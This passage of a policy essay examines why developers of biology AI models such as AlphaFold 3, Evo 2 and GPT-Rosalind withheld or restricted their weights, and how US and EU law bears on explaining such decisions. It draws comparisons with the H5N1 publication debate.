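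Within days, a group of scientists wrote an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which more than a thousand people signed. They argued that without the code, other scientists could not test the paper's claims or build on them, and that *Nature* had not followed its own policy on sharing. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal. He had asked for the code repeatedly during the review and had not received it, but the journal published the paper anyway. The usual check on academic developers, in which an expert reviewer asks for such material on the public's behalf, had therefore failed.

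*Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, *AlphaFold3 — Why Did Nature Publish It Without Its Code?* (2024). The editors wrote that private companies fund most of the world's research and development, and that much of it never appears in a journal. They wanted companies to submit their work for review, and their policy allowed exceptions to full sharing. They also mentioned that editors may consider biosecurity. These reasons explain why a journal might accept a paper without code, but not why DeepMind withheld the code from readers.

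DeepMind's explanation was largely commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against the ability of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, to develop drugs. DeepMind also said it had consulted more than 50 experts on matters including biosecurity. It took some precautions on the website. According to Hanke and colleagues, it looked into screening requests and blocking a small number of viral proteins there. Those controls suggest a possible safety argument for withholding the weights, but DeepMind did not rely on one.

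The terms on which DeepMind later shared the model also suggest that commerce mattered more than biosecurity. In November 2024 it published the code for non-commercial use and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. Users may not train a competing model on the output. Carter and Butchello describe the same division, in which anyone can use the website but downloads are limited to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. A graduate student can therefore get the weights, while a drug company with its own biosafety staff cannot. This restriction makes sense as a way to protect Isomorphic's business, but as protection against biological weapons it would exclude many of the most accountable users.

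Any case for withholding AlphaFold 3 on safety grounds also soon weakened. Within a week of the release, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a model of similar reported accuracy, with weights that even companies could use.

### ESM3 and Evo 2: removing the data and saying so

Developers of two other models removed some of the dangerous ability before publishing the weights. One was EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, which announced the protein model ESM3 in 2024. It sold access to the largest version, which has 98 billion weights, and published ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion, for non-commercial research. In *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (2025), Thomas Hayes and colleagues explained that they had trained ESM3-open without viral sequences or sequences connected with a US government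 list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The developers also measured how the omission affected the model. It became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting what a mutation would do, but performed about as well as before on other proteins. A scientist who reads this knows what type of material is missing and can decide whether the model will still be useful; a vaccine researcher, for example, would probably look for another one.

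EvolutionaryScale reported that it had also consulted outside experts before releasing ESM3-open, and that they agreed the benefits of release far outweighed the risks. Few developers of biology models had described any outside review. Hanke and colleagues write that developers generally choose safeguards case by case, without external testing to confirm that they work. Still, EvolutionaryScale's report is only its own summary of the experts' opinions. To judge how much weight to give it, readers would need to know what evidence the experts examined and whether they could have stopped the release. The review also supported publishing the small model, while EvolutionaryScale had a commercial reason to keep the larger ones private whatever the experts thought.

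The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, had less commercial reason to hold anything back. In 2025 it released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, and published the weights, code and training data. Garyk Brixi and colleagues explained in *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* that they had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. They did so to reduce the risk that someone would use the model to design a dangerous virus. When they tested Evo 2, they found that it had little ability to predict how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect people.

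Because Arc published the model and said what data it had left out of training, other researchers could test how hard the omission was to reverse. James Black and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and reported in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025) that it regained some of the missing ability. Hanke and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, conclude that people can undo data filtering by reintroducing the omitted data. How much this matters depends on whether the fine-tuned model would help anyone make a more dangerous virus than existing methods would, which the study did not establish.

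By describing what it had omitted, Arc told would-be attackers what to add back, but anyone familiar with the subject could have guessed that. The description also gave scientists a claim they could test and, in part, refute. Arc's explanation is the best from a biology developer because Arc named the hazard and the measure it took against it, and reported how well that measure worked. The explanation was also easier to give than most because Arc was publishing the weights and had no secret model to describe.

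### GPT-Rosalind: the reason came later

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a language model adapted for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. Only approved organisations could use it, and at first these had to be business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation seeking access had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure system. OpenAI explained why it excluded everyone else only in general terms, saying that it wanted to maintain strong safeguards against biological misuse.

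TIME journalists could not work out why OpenAI had restricted this model in particular, according to a summary of their article by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that giving access to trusted partners let the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk. That advantage of restricted access would apply equally to almost any powerful model.

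Holding back GPT-Rosalind was harder to explain than holding back a hacking model would have been. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, told TIME that developers can test fairly easily whether a model breaks into computer systems. Biological work takes many steps in a laboratory, and it was less clear that releasing GPT-Rosalind would lead to harm. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said there were also far fewer real cases of biological misuse to learn from. OpenAI could have said this itself, since uncertainty can be a good reason for caution as long as the developer states it.

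OpenAI gave a clearer explanation in June, when it described the next version in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). It had trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so it relied mainly on checking users. The model would still refuse malicious requests that could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not have the automated monitors that OpenAI uses to block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. OpenAI withheld the model from the public because it lacked protections that would have hindered scientists.

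The test results support that explanation better than a claim of exceptional danger. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", but it had given the same rating to GPT-5.5, the general model it used to make the new one. On tests of virology and of the knowledge needed to create biological threats, the specialised model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses about ten times as much computing power to answer. OpenAI said this was because it had not specifically trained the specialised model in those subjects. A reader who saw only the "High" rating would have misunderstood why the company restricted the model.

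OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind concerns hosted use, and the company did not separately explain why it kept the weights private. The reason it did give would also apply to the weights. But OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5.5 private too, so GPT-Rosalind's special features cannot be the whole explanation.

### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI then presented restricted access as a way to help defenders. It argued that people who prevent and respond to biological threats should have tools at least as powerful as the threats. In May 2026 it launched a programme to support groups working on pandemic preparedness, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The first groups included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI separately opened the model to selected US government and allied bodies, including Lawrence Livermore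 National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures.

OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) said the company wanted trusted partners to build strong defences before less responsible people could use similar capabilities for harm. This is an argument for an embargo window, but OpenAI did not say when the window would close or what defences would have to be in place. It may not have long to decide, because TIME's journalists concluded from how far open models had trailed closed ones that a public model as capable as GPT-Rosalind could appear by the end of 2026.

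In the plan, OpenAI also said it would publish high-level findings and methods where this would improve public understanding without creating information hazards. That limit is sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself which findings were too dangerous to share, and it did not promise to tell the public when it left something out.

By September OpenAI was offering GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide and had set a date to begin charging its published prices. This widened access without moving towards general release. The company also continued to publish information about its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated October 30, lists a test about how coronaviruses enter cells that was not among the tests for the June version. Even without the scores, scientists can tell from such a list which abilities the company is watching.

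### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Each of these developers had to decide alone how dangerous its model was and who could have it. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to give developers a common way to decide. They propose four risk levels, with stricter checks on users at higher levels. Checks would also be stricter for downloading the full model than for using it through an API, where the host can watch for misuse.

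| Risk level | Example from Carter and Butchello | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene-therapy virus to evade immunity and is unlikely to work on others | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
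| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To set the level, a developer considers how someone could misuse the model, using a list of scenarios for eight types of tool. Three things can raise the level: new laboratory data that nobody else has, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello adapted the scenarios from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. They describe their guidance as a starting point because experts have not yet agreed on how to test these models or assign them to levels.

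The examples still help with the earlier cases. AlphaFold 3 most resembles the level 1 example, which anyone could download. If that comparison is right, biosecurity gave DeepMind little reason to withhold the weights. Evo 2 is closer to the level 2 example, so Arc might reasonably have asked people to register before downloading it. The missing viral data could justify a lower level, though.

The checks on users start with an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, someone also confirms the person's identity, for instance by video call, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. At level 4, the developer examines the project by reading grant documents or asking a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello modelled these steps on how companies that sell made-to-order DNA check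 their customers. For levels 3 and 4, they also advise developers to forbid users from passing the model on.

These checks take money and staff time that many university laboratories do not have. They can also be unfair, because people at well-known institutions can prove their legitimacy more easily than those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One person interviewed for the framework also warned that some scientists might be afraid to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello therefore want the organisations that host models to use transparent, defensible and consistent criteria for admitting users.

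They recommend little more than that on public explanation. They ask developers to record what they learn from managing access and to work with other developers on best practices, and they expect the framework to reassure funders, policymakers and the public that scientists are acting responsibly. But they do not ask developers to announce a model's risk level or say which misuse scenario led to it. An outsider could therefore learn how to apply for a restricted model without learning why the developer restricted it.

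## Does any law require developers to give reasons?

None of the main American or European laws on advanced AI requires a developer to tell the public why it keeps a model's weights private. Most of the public duties in these laws, such as publishing a report on the model, begin only when a company offers the model to customers. But some laws require confidential reports on models that companies use only internally, and California makes developers justify what they cut from the documents they publish.

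### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

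The duty to publish begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to someone outside the company to use, modify or copy (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Both hosted use and publishing the weights count. By then, the developer must publish a transparency report giving the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

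A transparency report can help outsiders judge a decision to withhold weights, because it shows what the company tested and found. But the company doesn't have to explain how those findings relate to the decision, and it could publish a compliant report on a hosted model without mentioning that the weights were private.

The duty to publish also applies to some models that the public can't use. SB 53 makes an exception for access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer that shares a model only with outside testers doesn't have to publish. But Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in the legal sense when it gave selected companies access, because they were using it to find flaws in their own software.

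A developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A large developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. A developer can describe the risk from internal use without explaining why it keeps the model from the public, so even the state may never learn its reasons.

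The public can learn how a large developer makes such decisions in general, because the company must publish a framework that covers how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and protects unreleased weights from theft. If the company fails to follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company could therefore make an enforceable promise to explain its decisions by writing into the framework that it will publish a statement of reasons whenever it withholds a model over a dangerous capability. It could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish a justification for the change within 30 days.

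### Justifying a redaction

The closest these laws come to requiring developers to explain withholding is a rule about redacting documents, which does not cover withholding models. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

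Suppose a developer removes a result from a virology test because it would show which laboratory steps the model can help with. The developer would have to say that it removed a test result for public safety, but it wouldn't have to reveal the result. If it withheld the whole model instead, it wouldn't have to tell the public that it had done so or why.

A statement of reasons could follow this rule. Readers would learn whether the developer was protecting the public or its trade secrets, which several companies' explanations for withholding models left unclear. The five-year rule also preserves the evidence so that someone with authority can check it later. But the developer decides how much it can safely say, and SB 53 does not require anyone to review redactions routinely. In practice, the attorney general would need some reason to suspect an unjustified redaction before investigating.

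SB 53 also affects explanations that developers give voluntarily. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large company could face a penalty for claiming that it withheld a model because of a biological danger if its own tests had ruled that danger out. The ban makes voluntary explanations more trustworthy, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against them, since the company in this example would have faced no penalty for saying nothing.

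### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers took the definition of "deploy", the transparency report and the redaction rule almost unchanged from SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). As under SB 53, developers send summaries of risk from internal use to the state in confidence. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

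The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could then have explained some decisions not to release a model by saying that the law required them. The final version dropped that prohibition, so developers still make these decisions for their own reasons.

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not what its models can do. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to issue a regulation requiring a statement of reasons, without new legislation, though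 a developer could argue in court that this exceeded the office's powers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, deployment triggers the transparency report and the redaction rule is the same as in the other two states. But the auditor may see the unredacted documents, so someone outside the company could check whether a redaction hid a danger or an embarrassment. The auditor checks compliance with the act, so they would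 consider a decision to withhold a model only if the company's framework governed it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its duties on providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the European market, including through an API. The Act's definition of such a model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the duties again depend mainly on release.

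The EU's AI Act itself requires developers to tell the public less than California's SB 53 does. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must document how it trained and tested a model and give this to the authorities if they ask. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. The only document about the model it must publish is a summary of the training content. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's voluntary code for providers recommends publishing the other documentation but doesn't require it.

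A provider can avoid most of this paperwork by publishing the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, though it must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption presumably exists because outsiders can examine a published model themselves. A company that withholds a modest model's weights therefore has more paperwork than one that publishes them. The amount is the same whether it withholds them for safety or for profit, and it doesn't have to give its reason.

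The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Publishing the weights of a dangerous frontier model therefore does not reduce its developer's paperwork. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its release. It is less clear what the Act requires of a developer that never intends to put its model on the European market.

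The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) comes closer to requiring reasons. Companies that sign the code agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If the risks are unacceptable, the company must reduce them before it goes ahead. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it can do this by staging access to the model, so limited release can be a safeguard.

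A company that goes ahead with a release must explain, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that justification fail. This is close to what a good statement of reasons would contain, but the company writes it to defend releasing a model. The code has no matching requirement for a company that decides against release. The public sees at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive material. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

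The developer's choice about access therefore determines who learns what:

| What the developer does | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted use and keeps the weights private | Public report on the model, with no reason for the private weights | Documentation for authorities and business users; public summary of training content |
| Gives selected partners access | Probably the same public report, unless the partners mainly evaluate the model | Probably the same duties, if the partners are in the EU and the access is commercial |
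| Uses the model only internally | Confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Possibly notice to the Commission and safety duties for the most capable models |
| Publishes the weights | Public report on the model | Less documentation, unless the model has systemic risk |

Most biological AI models fall outside all of these rules. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of the American threshold. The state laws also cover only models that are trained on broad data and have a wide range of uses, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. GPT-Rosalind is probably an exception, because OpenAI adapted it from a large general model and the state laws count the computing power used for the original toward the threshold.

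### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government briefly required companies to report on models they hadn't released. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department what it planned, who held the weights, how it protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. The duty began with training and applied whether or not the company released the model. But the information went to the government, not the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

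The same order led to NTIA's 2024 report on open weights. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting their publication or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and prepare to act if they grew. NTIA was asking when the government should stop developers from publishing weights, not what developers should say when they choose to withhold them.

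The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that federal agencies must develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The process also assumes that a release is coming, so a company that plans to keep its model internal has no particular reason to take part.

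The public has learned little from the process. The administration finalised the testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra. If a review persuaded a company to keep a model private, the company could keep both the review and its result secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework because people outside government could not tell what standards the administration was asking companies to meet.

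### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace this voluntary system, but the most recent accounts, from September to November 2026, describe only proposals. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. In a court challenge, the government would have to defend its reasons for blocking a model. A company that withheld a model on its own initiative could still choose whether to explain why.

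A separate bipartisan bill deals with disclosure directly. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Whether such a law would help with withheld models depends on what triggers the disclosure requirement. If it tied disclosure to deployment, as the state laws do, it would also fail to cover models that are never deployed.

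Anthropic has drafted a third bill and shared it with members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and public reports on new models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any imminent risk of the most serious kinds. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use, so its power could extend to models used only inside a company. Baker Botts mentions no duty to explain a decision not to release a model. On November 5 the firm described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

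Anthropic's bill and the Senate draft on blocking releases would both partly override state AI laws, so Congress could, depending on the final wording, remove California's redaction rule without enacting anything similar.

A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more relevant to models that companies keep to themselves. It would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. It is meant to give Washington a closer look at that work, but a company could describe how it used an internal model without saying why it had not released the model.

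### Could an American law compel a statement of reasons?

A developer could challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome would depend heavily on what kind of speech the court thought the law required. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled statements, and the government usually loses under that test, which requires it to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

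The most threatening precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they made a company state its views on politically contested subjects and the reports were not commercial speech. It suggested the state might instead require a company to disclose a sample of the posts it had removed, without having to explain why it removed them. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

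That suggestion would be little help to a legislature that wanted developers to explain why they withhold weights. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material. AI companies could argue that requiring them to assess a model's dangers similarly compels them to express an opinion. The state could answer that it was asking about weapons and cyberattacks, and was not using the company to police lawful speech.

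A later Ninth Circuit ruling is more favourable to disclosure. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about large price increases, including the factors behind them. So a state can sometimes make a company explain a business decision. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, which makes sense because they concern the price of a drug on sale. A hosted model is also a product on sale, so the same reasoning could support a duty to explain why its weights are private. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can buy or use, so the First Amendment may give developers the most protection when they stay silent about the models the public knows least about.

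Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over a related California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The decision is somewhat encouraging for AI disclosure laws, but it is an early ruling by a trial court, and a description of training data is closer to plain fact than a company's reasons for withholding weights.

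A law would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it required companies to disclose facts: that they had withheld the weights, which dangerous abilities they had tested for, what they found and who reviewed the results. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly a technical question, but whether that danger justifies withholding the weights is publicly controversial, so requiring a company's opinion on it would look more like the law in *X Corp.* The government could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and few judges would disagree. But it would still have to explain why the public needed the statement when a confidential report to a regulator might serve the same purpose with less intrusion.

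The current administration may well side with the companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. After the June order, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

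## What happened when life scientists withheld dangerous results?

Biologists were deciding whether to publish dangerous results long before AI developers had dangerous models to release. Like AI developers, they have usually had no legal duty to tell the public their reasons. In several cases the scientists, their government advisers or their editors explained their decisions anyway, and enough time has passed to judge how sound some of those explanations were.

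### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a strain of bird flu, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research to find out whether the virus could become a pandemic threat in nature. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

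The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that people could misuse, whether the journals should publish the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. The board had favoured openness in 2005, when it supported full publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

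NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on December 20 that this time the board had recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain more fully why they had done the research, how it might benefit public health, and what they had done to keep it safe. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who did not have to follow it.

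The main finding was already public, because Fouchier had presented it at a conference in Malta that September (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). The board was therefore trying to protect only the method. Similarly, Anthropic later announced what Mythos Preview could do but kept the model from the public.

### What the board told the public

Readers could learn from NIH's short statement alone what the scientists had found, what the board wanted removed, and why. DeepMind's single sentence about AlphaMissense gave readers much less. Twenty-two members of the board went further on January 31, 2012, and published their reasons in *Science*. The article was reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

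The members feared that the details would help a person, organisation or government make a virus that could cause a deadlier pandemic than the one in 1918. They called the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and said the world was not ready for such an outbreak. But they accepted that people needed a warning, because until these experiments nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. They argued that publishing the result without the method would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the risk. They were unanimous, and acknowledged that their advice had no precedent in the life sciences.

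Outsiders could test parts of this argument without seeing the papers. For instance, the members cited a death rate of 59%, based only on confirmed cases. In *Seroevidence for H5N1 Influenza Infections in Humans* (2012), Taia Wang, Michael Parides and Peter Palese pooled studies of blood samples from more than 12,000 people and found signs of past infection in 1 to 2% of them. If those infections were real, many mild cases had been missed and the true death rate was lower. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, and a colleague replied that some of the studies had counted people as infected on weak evidence. The two sides could debate the death rate because the board had given its figure and the source.

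Only people who had read the manuscripts could judge whether the missing details would help an attacker. The board's article also did not discuss how easily a skilled virologist could work out those details from what the journals would still print. The case for redaction depended on this, because it determined the marginal risk of publishing in full.

### An access scheme that nobody would run

The board wanted to keep the details from attackers but not from health officials, who might use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In its December statement, NIH said the government was working on secure access for people "with a legitimate need". According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider printing shortened papers only if flu researchers and public health officials could get the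 full versions. In the meantime, the journals postponed publication, and leading flu researchers paused this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to discuss how to handle the papers. Under tight security, they read both the full and redacted versions. They reported that knowledgeable scientists could have worked out the missing information without much difficulty, because neither team had used new methods. This undermined the main reason for redacting the papers.

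The group also found that it could not set up an access scheme quickly. A scheme would have needed rules for who qualified, an organisation to choose among applicants, and a way to send the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them secret, all in line with the laws of many countries. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication after a public explanation of the research and a safety review of further work on the viruses.

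The WHO meeting was the best outside test of the board's advice, but the participants were not neutral, because they included people directly involved in the research, its oversight or its possible publication. Everyone else had to take their word that an expert could work out the withheld details.

American policy offered no obvious alternative. A 1985 presidential directive let the government either leave basic research open or classify it, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts it. Classifying these papers was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

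A developer that withholds a model's weights and promises managed access is in a similar position to the US government in December 2011. The promise makes withholding seem less harmful to legitimate users, but outsiders should not treat it as a reason to support the decision until they know who will run the scheme and how to apply.

### The second vote

At the end of March 2012, the government called the board back to consider revised versions of both papers. Members questioned the authors and heard from flu experts, health officials and journal editors. They also saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified briefing on security. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

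NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought that neither revised paper would let anyone misuse the research in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. One author had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it from other ferrets. The majority also thought that the findings could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding health information.

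The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and concluded the opposite, that Fouchier's paper would immediately and directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted its benefit, since existing monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous virus before it spread, and wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had. The board later acknowledged in its draft report that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

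Experts with full access to the evidence can therefore disagree about what a document would enable someone to do. The board published the vote and the minority's reasons, which at least let outsiders see how uncertain the decision was. In the explanations described so far, no AI company reported how many people inside the company disagreed.

Outsiders had more trouble working out why the board had changed its mind. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the board cited new evidence that the findings were valuable for monitoring, but did not elaborate on it. The board's briefing was also classified. Osterholm, who had seen all of this, complained in a letter that the meeting was "one-sided" and that its organisers had designed it to produce the outcome it reached. CTV News reported his objection that the board had heard how important the findings were for monitoring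 but not how well existing monitoring worked.

The failed access scheme may also have contributed to the board's reversal. At the March meeting, officials told the board that they had not yet found a way to share the details securely. Berns said afterwards that the lack of a workable alternative was one of the reasons for the reversal. The official findings called for such a scheme in future cases but did not say that its absence had affected anyone's vote. Someone who read only the findings would have thought that the board reversed its advice solely because the papers were safer and more useful than it had believed.

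The health secretary and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. The Dutch government separately reviewed Fouchier's research and required him to get an export licence, and *Science* published his paper in June. Anyone could now read the details the board had wanted to remove, but Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the arguments for and against publishing remained largely unresolved. Scientists could check what the papers contained, but not whether anyone dangerous would have the skill and desire to use them.

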